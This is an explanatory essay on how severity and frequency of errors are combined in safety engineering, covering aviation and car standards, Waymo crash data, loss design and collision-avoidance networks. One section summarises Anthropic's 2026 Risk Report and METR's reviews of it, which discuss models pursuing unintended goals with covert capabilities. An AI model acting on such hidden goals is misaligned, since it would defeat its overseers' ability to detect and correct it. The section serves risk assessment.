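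The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever (Heaven) and the other to low rewards forever (Hell), and the learner has no information about which is which. Some earlier theories avoid this problem by judging a learner only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard a learner in Hell does perfectly, since no action there is better than another. The 2025 paper instead starts the learner and the mentor from the same point, lets each follow its own path, and compares their total rewards.

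This makes sublinear regret a much stronger guarantee. Suppose the mentor earns one unit at every step and the learner earns nothing after a catastrophe. A catastrophe in the first half of T steps then adds at least T/2 units to the learner's regret. If expected regret is at most √T, the chance of such a catastrophe is at most 2/√T, or 0.2% for a million steps. A catastrophe near the end loses little reward, so the bound limits the chance of a late catastrophe less tightly.

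The proof has three parts. The first takes any good method for ordinary online learning, which receives the right answer at every step, and converts it into one that receives the answer only at randomly selected steps. The second adds the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which gives a method that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that every method with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the method. This is possible because the learner never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one chosen to describe how the learner's actions change the situations it will meet.

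Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Earlier work with mentors had proved this only for a finite number of situations, where a learner with enough time can ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, arguing that a real system never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their result still depends on the assumptions about the mentor, the set of policies and the measure of distance, and the guarantees still weaken sharply when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. They defend the distance assumption with the example of X-rays, where a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the images would place the two far apart, but finding such a description is a large part of the task.

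### When safety rests on limited capabilities

Developers of today's most capable AI systems can't use these theorems to show that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on simpler arguments. It covers the danger that, in high-stakes settings, the company's models might act on goals nobody intended (misalignment). Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. The report rated the overall danger "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

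Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to be aligned. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

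In the terms of the debate safety case, an argument from limited capabilities concerns Z, the number of bad actions a catastrophe would take, or whether the model could cause a catastrophe at all. It doesn't require a low error rate. This helps while models are weak, because testers can observe what a model fails to do much more easily than they can rule out a one-in-a-million bad action, but the argument stops working as models improve.

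Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. They found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Success at long software tasks isn't the same as the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the fact that a harmful plan needs many steps offers less protection against a model that can carry out long plans. They also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to notice when we can no longer rely on that protection.

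Anthropic says its own assessment is limited partly because the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and because capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had much more access to the company's data, covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

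## How do safety engineers combine frequency and severity?

Safety engineers set a separate limit on frequency for each level of severity, instead of judging a system by a single error rate. They rate severity by what happens to the aircraft or car and the people involved, not by the kind of mistake a component made. To use a classifier's error rate as evidence under these rules, an engineer has to know what its errors lead to.

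### Risk in law and engineering

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and "the severity of ..." (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law in July 2026, but the definition is unchanged in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a copy of the amended text. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

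The definition does not specify how to combine the two quantities. Multiplying them makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death equal to a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths. A regulator who wants to be stricter about the second can set limits by severity instead. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, regardless of how many errors caused it.

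The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk in much the same way. It considers a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out together. The level depends on the use, so an aircraft safe enough for a military mission may not be safe enough for paying passengers. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

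### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, use nearly the same scheme for large airplanes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) describes the aim, which is that the more severe a failure condition is, the less probable it should be. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, whichever component caused it. The current edition, *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), has five severity classes. The lowest class is for failure conditions that have no effect on safety, and it has no probability limit. The last column of this table shows how long a failure-free test would have to run to establish each limit at 95% confidence.

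| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only | 3,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
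| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Starting from major failures, each step up in severity lowers the allowed rate by a factor of 100. If the classes are meant to contribute equally to expected harm, this amounts to treating a hazardous failure as 100 times as harmful as a major one, and a catastrophic failure as 10,000 times as harmful as a major one.

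Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, also gives the figure of one in a billion for the European rules. The figure comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The European guidance therefore set a target for new designs of no more than one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. It divided that target among about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, a number assumed for convenience rather than counted, which left a limit of one per billion hours for each condition.

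Suppose a learned camera system looks for nearby aircraft. It classifies ten images per second and gets one in a million wrong, so it makes 0.036 errors per flight hour. If it mistakes a bird for an aircraft and the crew dismisses the alert, the effect is minor. If the same error makes the autopilot turn sharply, it could injure passengers, and the effect is major or hazardous. If the system misses an aircraft on a collision course and nobody else notices, the effect is catastrophic.

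To meet the limits, at most one error in 3,600 may have a major effect, one in 360,000 a hazardous effect, and one in 36 million a catastrophic effect. The error rate doesn't determine the actual shares. The timing of errors matters too. Software can ignore one misclassified image among many correctly classified ones, but not 50 misclassified images in a row, and both patterns can produce the same error rate.

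The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. But their most severe class is broad, so the loss of an airliner with 50 people aboard has the same limit as the loss of one with 500.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses three ratings instead of one. Engineers rate a malfunction in a particular driving situation for:

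- severity, from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from 0 to 4, which measures how often the situation arises
- controllability, from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the driver or other people involved could hardly prevent the harm.

If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the integrity level. A sum of 10 gives level D, which is the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

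The following ratings, chosen for illustration, show how the scheme would treat the errors of a classifier that recognizes pedestrians.

| Error and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian on a city street, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Misses a pedestrian on a city street, attentive driver who can brake | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Takes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes hard on a highway, with a car close behind | 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
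| Takes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes at walking speed | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |

In the first two rows, the classifier makes the same error on the same image, and only the presence of a driver changes the level. In the last two, the same false alarm is dangerous or harmless depending on the car's speed and the traffic around it. An error rate measured on photographs therefore can't show whether the car meets its requirement.

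The integrity level determines how strictly engineers must develop and check a system. The standard also sets target rates for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one in 100 million hours at level D, but none for software. A classifier that runs as its developers built it and still misses a pedestrian has no fault in the usual sense. The National Academies point to a companion standard, ISO 21448, for such cases, in which a system works as intended but meets a situation it can't handle.

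### Three billion hours

If failures occur at a constant rate, the bound for a test without errors applies to hours instead of cases. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes ln(20) × 10⁹, or about three billion, hours without a failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fixed the cause, they would have a different system and, strictly, would have to restart the test.

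Two papers from 1993 made this a standard argument about software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method can establish such rates with a practical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record lets one predict. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should expect the next t hours to be failure-free with probability

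t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 is only one half.

Using a second classifier as a backup can reduce missed aircraft, but how much depends on whether the two classifiers' misses are independent. If each misses one aircraft in 30,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same aircraft about once in 900 million encounters. But if the second also misses one in 100 of the aircraft that the first misses, the joint rate is one in three million, 300 times as high. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because that would take as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. In radiology experiments by Wind and colleagues, groups of three models often chose the same wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt that learned models err independently.

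Aviation guidance therefore requires stricter development and checking for software that could contribute to more severe failure conditions, rather than requiring developers to demonstrate a failure rate by testing. This approach depends on a specification, a written account of what the program must do in each situation, so that engineers can check the code against it. The National Academies note that such methods generally don't fit machine learning, where developers supply examples instead of a specification. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

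### The gap in error rates

The National Academies call a 5% error rate on ImageNet, the photograph benchmark, excellent performance, but critical subsystems are required to fail at rates below 10⁻⁹. They consider this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Better classifiers have barely narrowed it. Greedy Soups, the more accurate model in the study by Vasudevan and colleagues, still made real errors on about 1.2% of photographs, more than ten million times 10⁻⁹.

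However, one rate counts errors per photograph and the other counts dangerous failures, usually per hour of operation. A car's camera takes thousands of pictures per hour, which makes the gap larger, but most wrong labels do not lead to a crash, which makes it smaller. The comparison is good evidence that nobody can certify a critical system by pointing to its classifier's accuracy, though it doesn't show that a system containing such a classifier must be unsafe. The National Academies conclude that designers should expect substantial uncertainty in what a system perceives and build the rest of the system to cope with it.

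### Four ways to limit harm

Varshney and Alemzadeh apply four strategies from older branches of engineering to machine learning. An engineer can use all of them without knowing the exact error rate.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by filling an airship with a gas that can't burn rather than hydrogen. For learned models, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend rules that people can read and features that cause the outcome. A team predicting which IBM employees would resign could see from such rules that its model relied on contracts that bound the staff of an acquired company for a fixed period. That pattern would not last, so the team could exclude it. Excluding it removes a source of error, but inherently safe design can also limit severity. For example, a hospital could let its triage classifier move patients up the queue but never down. A patient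 it misjudged would then wait about as long as they would without the classifier, plus any delay from patients it had moved ahead.

A safety reserve is extra strength beyond the expected load. Let θ stand for something uncertain about future cases, such as how common each kind of patient will be. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of classifier h, and R\*(θ) the lowest expected loss possible if θ were known. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest choosing the h that minimizes

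the maximum over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ),

or the corresponding difference. A simpler reserve works for the triage classifier whose errors are unrelated to severity. Suppose the rarest group might grow from 0.1% of patients to 0.3%. At an error rate of 1%, the expected harm would rise from 0.119 to about 0.32 units per patient. To keep it at 0.119 even then, the hospital would need an error rate of 0.37%, a safety factor of about 2.7.

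A system that fails safely remains safe when it can't do its job, like a train that stops when the driver lets go of a switch. A classifier can do this by leaving some cases to a person, as in Rava and Gang's method. Developers often set it to do so when a case lies close to the boundary between two classes, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little where there were no training data. They would send every case with a rare combination of features to a person. A system that has only milliseconds to decide needs an automatic fallback instead. The National Academies suggest that a car that meets something unfamiliar should slow down and leave more space. Slowing from 30 to 20 miles per hour removes more than half of the car's energy of motion, so a crash does less harm even if the car has misidentified the object. But existing methods have difficulty recognizing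 unfamiliar inputs, so the car may not slow down when it should.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core design, such as audits, training and warnings. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose simulating rare hazards, such as noisy sensors or a novice's wrong commands, to check whether the learned controls still make safe decisions. Alemzadeh and others studied 14 years of incident reports to learn what had gone wrong and how severe the results were. Robots had interrupted operations or caused minor injuries despite mechanisms meant to make them fail safely. An older European guide for aircraft, *AMJ 25.1309*, says that a safe design usually needs two or more design principles together.

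### Crash rates by severity

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports its crashes by how badly they hurt people. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly grouped events into four severity classes, from S0 to S3. The 6.1 million miles Waymo had driven with trained operators aboard were enough to detect moderate to large differences in S0 and S1 events, but the more severe S2 and S3 events were too rare to detect such differences.

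In September 2026 Waymo published results for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver through June. It compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The ranges come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, the same method Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they treat the human figure as fixed.

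| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The evidence for a large reduction is strong at every severity level, but it is least precise for the most severe crashes. The upper end of the interval for Waymo's crash rate is about 1.3 times the lower end for crashes with any injury, and about 14 times the lower end for serious or fatal crashes.

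Waymo's injury crashes also appear to be milder. Serious or fatal crashes make up 1.6% of them, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. At the human share, Waymo would be expected to have about ten such crashes rather than three, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%. Reporting may explain part of the difference. Waymo must report every alleged injury, however small, and the correction for unreported human crashes is only an estimate. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it hasn't yet obtained the police report.

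The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, so front-to-rear crashes make up a much larger share of those that remain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only such shares between automated and human crashes, so it needs no mileage data but can't show whether any kind of crash has become rarer.

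These results cover the whole vehicle, including crashes that other drivers caused, and they apply to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash data as a check afterward.

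At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 14 million hours of driving, less than 0.5% of the three billion hours that aviation's strictest limit would require. The published figures combine serious injuries with deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an automated driver would need to go about 300 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

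## How should a loss be chosen so that it reflects safety?

Aviation's limits by severity class apply to a whole aircraft, but a developer who trains or tests a classifier needs a loss, which assigns a number to each error. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that the usual losses ignore how an error affects safety. In their example, a car camera that misses a pedestrian may cause the car to hit someone, which they class as catastrophic. If the camera reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes hard, which they class as only major. Zero-one loss assigns 1 to both errors despite this difference in severity.

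They take their remedy from Varshney's 2016 paper, which lets the loss depend on the situation x as well as on the prediction and the truth:

expected harm = E[L(x, prediction, truth)].

If the loss L also depends on x, it can reflect the car's speed and the traffic around it, as the car industry's safety ratings do. The safest classifier is then the one with the lowest expected harm, and developers can train a classifier directly on L.

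Delseny and colleagues have a reservation about the formula because it merges severity and probability into one average, while the aviation standard ARP4754A describes risk by both. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the ratio implied by aviation's limits for catastrophic and major failures. A change that causes one more miss but prevents 20,000 needless stops lowers the expected harm. It may also push the rate of misses above the limit for catastrophic failures, and the average wouldn't show this. Delseny and colleagues would like a definition that keeps the formula but ties it to severity, so that engineers could use it to state requirements such as safety factors. They leave open both this definition and how to estimate the harm.

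### Do raters agree on severity?

The agreement rate reported for the medical benchmark NOHARM does not show that experts rate the severity of harm consistently. The three doctors who rated each action agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate ones. But Wu and colleagues counted ratings as agreeing if all three fell within a three-point range on the nine-point scale, and the range from 7 to 9 runs from mild to severe harm. Three doctors who agreed only that a patient needed a drug, and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, would count as agreeing every time.

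A stricter and more informative figure is that on 84% of the actions, the three ratings were identical or one doctor differed from the other two by a single point. Ratings picked at random from 7, 8 and 9 would be this close 56% of the time, so the doctors did agree on severity to some extent. But a single point can still change an error's weight in the benchmark's score by a factor of up to eight.

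Wu and colleagues call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy". They count an error as severe only if all three doctors rate it severe. This prevents one alarmed doctor from making an error count as severe, but the severe-error rate then omits errors that two of the three considered severe.

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, found much weaker agreement on severity. Two language models graded 1,500 AI-written answers about eye patients, using reference answers from ophthalmologists. Misaghi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

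(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa was 0.86 for whether the diagnosis was right, 0.60 for whether the answer could do harm, and 0.37 for how severe the harm was. The last figure isn't comparable with NOHARM's 95.5%, because kappa corrects for chance and the raters were AI models instead of doctors. The three kappas are easier to compare with each other, and they suggest that raters who agree on whether an answer is wrong may still disagree about how bad it is, although some of the drop may come from severity having more grades to choose from.

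The two AI judges also disagreed about the total harm. For the group of strongest models, one found potential harm in 22.5% of answers and the other in 33.2%. Yet both found less harm, by 12.5 and 14.25 percentage points, when four models reviewed each other's answers and one of them wrote a joint answer. Noisy severity ratings may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems. A bound on expected harm needs more accurate ratings, because it depends on their actual values. If the severity of each harm is known only to within a factor of three, so is the expected harm.

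### Whose costs count?

Raters can agree on severity only after someone has decided which harms to count. Wu and colleagues told their doctors to rate medical harm to the patient and ignore costs to the health system. An unnecessary scan could then get a mild rating even if it delays a scan for someone who needs it more.

Varshney argued in a talk at the Carnegie Council that practitioners should try to encode all of society's values in the loss, so that algorithms can use them. For example, the loss should be higher when a spam filter hides an important email sent by your boss than when it hides an unimportant email. He acknowledged that others may see this differently and that finding the right loss is difficult and depends on the context.

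Varshney and Alemzadeh describe some of the obstacles to choosing such a loss. A loss depends on whose perspective it represents. The public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens on commercial aircraft, so a count of deaths alone would not match people's attitudes, even after adjusting for how much more they drive than fly. A robot or a car can also cause so many different outcomes that nobody could list them all, let alone ask people how they value each one. For these machines, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend learning about severity from data.

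It may also be better to leave some trade-offs out of the loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* discusses screening for prostate cancer, where a missed cancer can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause lasting side effects. Patients may agree about how bad death is but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Suppose one man would want treatment if his risk were above 5%, and another only if it were above 30%. For any risk in between, a classifier that outputs only "treat" or "don't treat" gives one of them the wrong advice.

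A classifier that outputs a probability lets people choose the risk at which they would act. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, favor this approach because the decision then depends on people's own values instead of a fixed standard. The probabilities have to be accurate only around the thresholds that people might use. If nobody would accept treatment at a risk below 5%, it doesn't matter whether the classifier can distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 2%. This approach works when there is time to ask someone. A self-driving car may have only a fraction of a second to brake, so its designers have to settle the trade-off between braking needlessly and failing to brake in advance.

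Fairness is another value that developers can handle outside the loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest capping the expected harm per person in a protected group, such as a racial minority, at 5/4 of the expected harm per person for everyone else. Suppose a classifier does 0.08 units of harm per person to 90% of people and 0.16 units to a protected group that makes up the other 10%. Its average harm is 0.088, which is lower than that of a classifier that does 0.09 units of harm to everyone. The 5/4 rule still excludes the first classifier because 0.16 is twice 0.08, and developers don't have to express the value of equality in units of harm.

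### Costs that depend on the rest of the system

Even people who agree on the value of every outcome can't price a classifier's error until they know what the system does with it. A missed parked car far down the road usually makes no difference to a self-driving car, while a missed car that is braking just ahead can cause a crash. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, therefore measure an error by how much it changes where the car plans to go. Their measure, called PKL, takes four steps:

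1. Train a planner, a program that takes a map and the objects seen in the past two seconds and gives the probability of each position the car might have over about the next four seconds. Philion and colleagues used 1.2 million recorded paths.
2. Give the planner the true objects around the car. Call its probabilities for a future moment t P_t.
3. Give it the objects that the detector reported instead, and call the new probabilities Q_t.
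4. Add up the relative entropy KL(P_t ‖ Q_t) over all the future moments.

A perfect detector has a PKL of zero, and so does one whose mistakes leave the plan unchanged. To test PKL, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance or speed. A standard benchmark score barely changed with which vehicles they removed, while PKL penalized the loss of close or fast vehicles more heavily. They also showed people two sets of errors in the same scene and asked which was more dangerous, using only pairs on which PKL and the standard score disagreed. The answer matched PKL in 79% of 730 responses. However, the respondents were untrained online workers, some of whom seem to have misunderstood the task, and the study measured their impressions of danger rather than actual crashes.

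PKL measures changes to a plan, not harm. For one leading detector, the moment with the worst score involved a false detection right in front of the car, which led the planner to predict a stop. A needless stop is the less severe of the two errors in the pedestrian example. Developers who want to measure harm would still have to estimate how severe the consequences of a changed plan are.

The score also depends on the planner. A planner that keeps long gaps may avoid a crash when a car goes undetected, while a more aggressive planner would crash. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises developers to verify the planner before using it for scoring, and to compare only scores from the same planner.

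Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate the probability that a whole system meets a formal requirement, for example that a car always stops for a pedestrian at a crossing. They start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. They combine it with the rules of the car's controller in a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and calculate the probability from that chain.

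An example shows how much the controller matters. Suppose a classifier misses a pedestrian in 10% of images and reports one who isn't there in 1%. The car takes five images before it is too late to brake, and errors in different images are independent.

| The controller brakes after | Fails to stop for a pedestrian | Stops at an empty crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Two detections in a row | 1.3% | 0.04% |

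With the same classifier, the second controller is more than 1,000 times as likely to fail to stop for a pedestrian. But a confusion matrix doesn't record whether errors repeat from one image to the next. If the classifier misses one in ten pedestrians in all five of their images, perhaps because of dark clothing, and always detects the others, both controllers fail to stop for 10% of pedestrians.

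Where the car drives also matters. Delseny and colleagues suppose that a car meets about one obstacle a minute in the city and one an hour in the countryside. A classifier that misses one obstacle in 1,000 then fails about 0.06 times per hour in the city and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside. A loss for the classifier alone therefore assumes a particular controller and place, and developers have to recompute it when either changes.

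### Can a miss cost too much?

Many people would say that no number of needless stops is worth a life. That suggests giving a miss an enormous cost, but the result is a classifier that flags nearly everything. In the toy example used earlier, dangerous and safe cases are equally common and their average scores are two standard deviations apart. The classifier with the lowest expected harm then has these error rates:

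| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 99.98% |

As the loss assigned to a miss grows without limit, the best classifier flags every case that has any chance of being dangerous, and a car that followed this rule would never move. The largest workable loss depends on how well the scores separate safe cases from dangerous ones. If the average scores of the two groups were six standard deviations apart instead of two, a loss of 10,000 per miss would lead to false alarms in only 7% of safe cases and misses in about three per million dangerous cases.

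A strict priority ordering is meant to put safety first without specifying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The developer picks the classifier with the lowest miss rate and considers false alarms only to break ties. A classifier that flags everything has no misses, so only another classifier with no misses can tie with it, and the ordering gives the same result as putting infinite weight on misses. The ordering also makes the choice depend too much on chance. A classifier with a measured miss rate of 2.00% is chosen over one with 2.01%, whatever their false-alarm rates, although few tests are large enough to tell the two apart.

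A hard limit on the miss rate, as in Neyman-Pearson classification, avoids both problems. But it puts no penalty on misses below the limit and allows no trade-off above it. Developers can combine a limit with a finite penalty for each miss below it. If that penalty is at least as large as the one for a false alarm, accepting extra misses to avoid a smaller number of false alarms no longer lowers the loss, as it can when only a lax limit applies.

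The strongest argument for assigning a finite loss to each kind of error is that the less serious error can also kill. Suppose half of missed pedestrians die, and one needless stop in 20,000 kills someone in a following car. A miss then causes as many deaths on average as 10,000 needless stops. If the developer makes the loss for a miss more than 10,000 times the loss for a needless stop, the car will brake so readily that more people die in total. A developer who puts saving lives above every other goal would therefore still choose finite losses, as long as that priority applies to outcomes and not to the classifier's mistakes.

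### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Engineers of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft face the same trade-off. A system that never alerts doesn't prevent any collisions, and one that alerts constantly disrupts flights. In the simplest case, where the system makes a single decision, it should alert when

(collision probability without an alert − collision probability with one) × cost(collision) > cost(alert).

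If the loss for a collision is 10,000 times the loss for an alert, the system alerts whenever doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. Raising the loss for a collision makes the system alert earlier and more often.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers compute a score for each piece of advice in 120 million situations, taking into account what may happen later, and the system gives the advice with the highest score.

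Extra penalties in the scores correct particular kinds of bad advice. For example, the system might end an alert while two aircraft are still heading for each other, then have to alert again. To discourage this, a penalty lowers the score for "clear of conflict" if an alert is in progress and the aircraft would come within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight. After a strong turn, another adjustment lowers the scores for "clear of conflict" and weak turns, so strong turns last longer.

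The table of scores takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes. They found the usual squared-error loss unsuitable because the two best scores are often close. If the true scores are −10.0 for a left turn and −10.2 for "clear of conflict", and the network outputs −10.15 and −10.05, both errors are small, but the advice changes from turning to doing nothing.

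They therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty when the network underestimates the score of the best advice or overestimates the score of any other. This penalty is four times as large for the best advice because there are four others. With this loss, the network kept 90% to 94% of the table's turn advice, compared with 72% to 74% with ordinary squared error.

The asymmetry preserves the order of the scores and does not weigh collisions against alerts, because the table's scores already include that trade-off. Counting how often the network's advice differs from the table's doesn't measure harm. The two differed in 2% of the situations, but the network had 18% fewer near-collisions than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues think this is because the network gives smoother results between the situations listed in the table.

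The network took 50 times as long to run, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering part of the table. They compared the small networks with an updated table in ten million simulated encounters. A reversal is a switch from advising a turn one way to advising a turn the other way.

| Version | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
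|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| Small networks, first version | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Small networks, second version | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Small networks, final version | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first version produced about 2,800 fewer alerts than the table for each extra near-collision. Ignoring reversals, the first version is preferable only if a near-collision is less than about 2,800 times as bad as an alert.

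The first version did badly partly because the penalty for ending alerts early makes the scores jump at the edge of the region where the penalty applies, and networks have trouble fitting such jumps. For the second version, Julian and colleagues left the penalty out of the training data and added it to the network's output afterward.

The asymmetric loss caused the remaining problem. It pushed the best score up and the others down, which widened the gap between them. When engineers later applied the adjustment that makes strong turns last longer, the table's advice changed as intended, but the network's advice changed much less. A loss that preserves the right decisions under one set of scores can therefore make a system hard to correct when those scores are adjusted. For the final version, Julian and colleagues included the adjustment when deciding which advice the loss should treat as best.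 The final networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, although the difference of 21 in ten million encounters could easily be chance.

### Choosing a classifier when costs are uncertain

Often nobody knows the exact costs of a classifier's errors, and people would set them differently. *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends averaging the classifier's performance over the plausible range of costs. Most researchers don't do this. The paper surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy, which assumes equal costs, was the most common measure at two of them.

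Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that the best threshold for acting is a probability of c. Let y be 1 for people who have the disease and 0 for others, and let s be the classifier's estimated probability. If c is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and b, the average cost per person is

(E[(y − clip(s))²] − E[(y − clip(y))²]) / (2(b − a)),

where clip(z) is the number between a and b that is closest to z. Clipping makes sense because an estimate above b leads to action at every threshold in the range, however far above b it is. If a = 0 and b = 1, the formula gives half the Brier score, a standard measure equal to the average squared error of the probabilities.

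The range of thresholds over which models are scored can change which one comes out best. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%, which amounts to treating a miss as between 32 and 59 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper compared four models that predict this risk, one of which was adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%. Over all possible thresholds, the adjusted model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with an average loss about 18% lower. Moderate changes to the ends of the range didn't alter this ranking.

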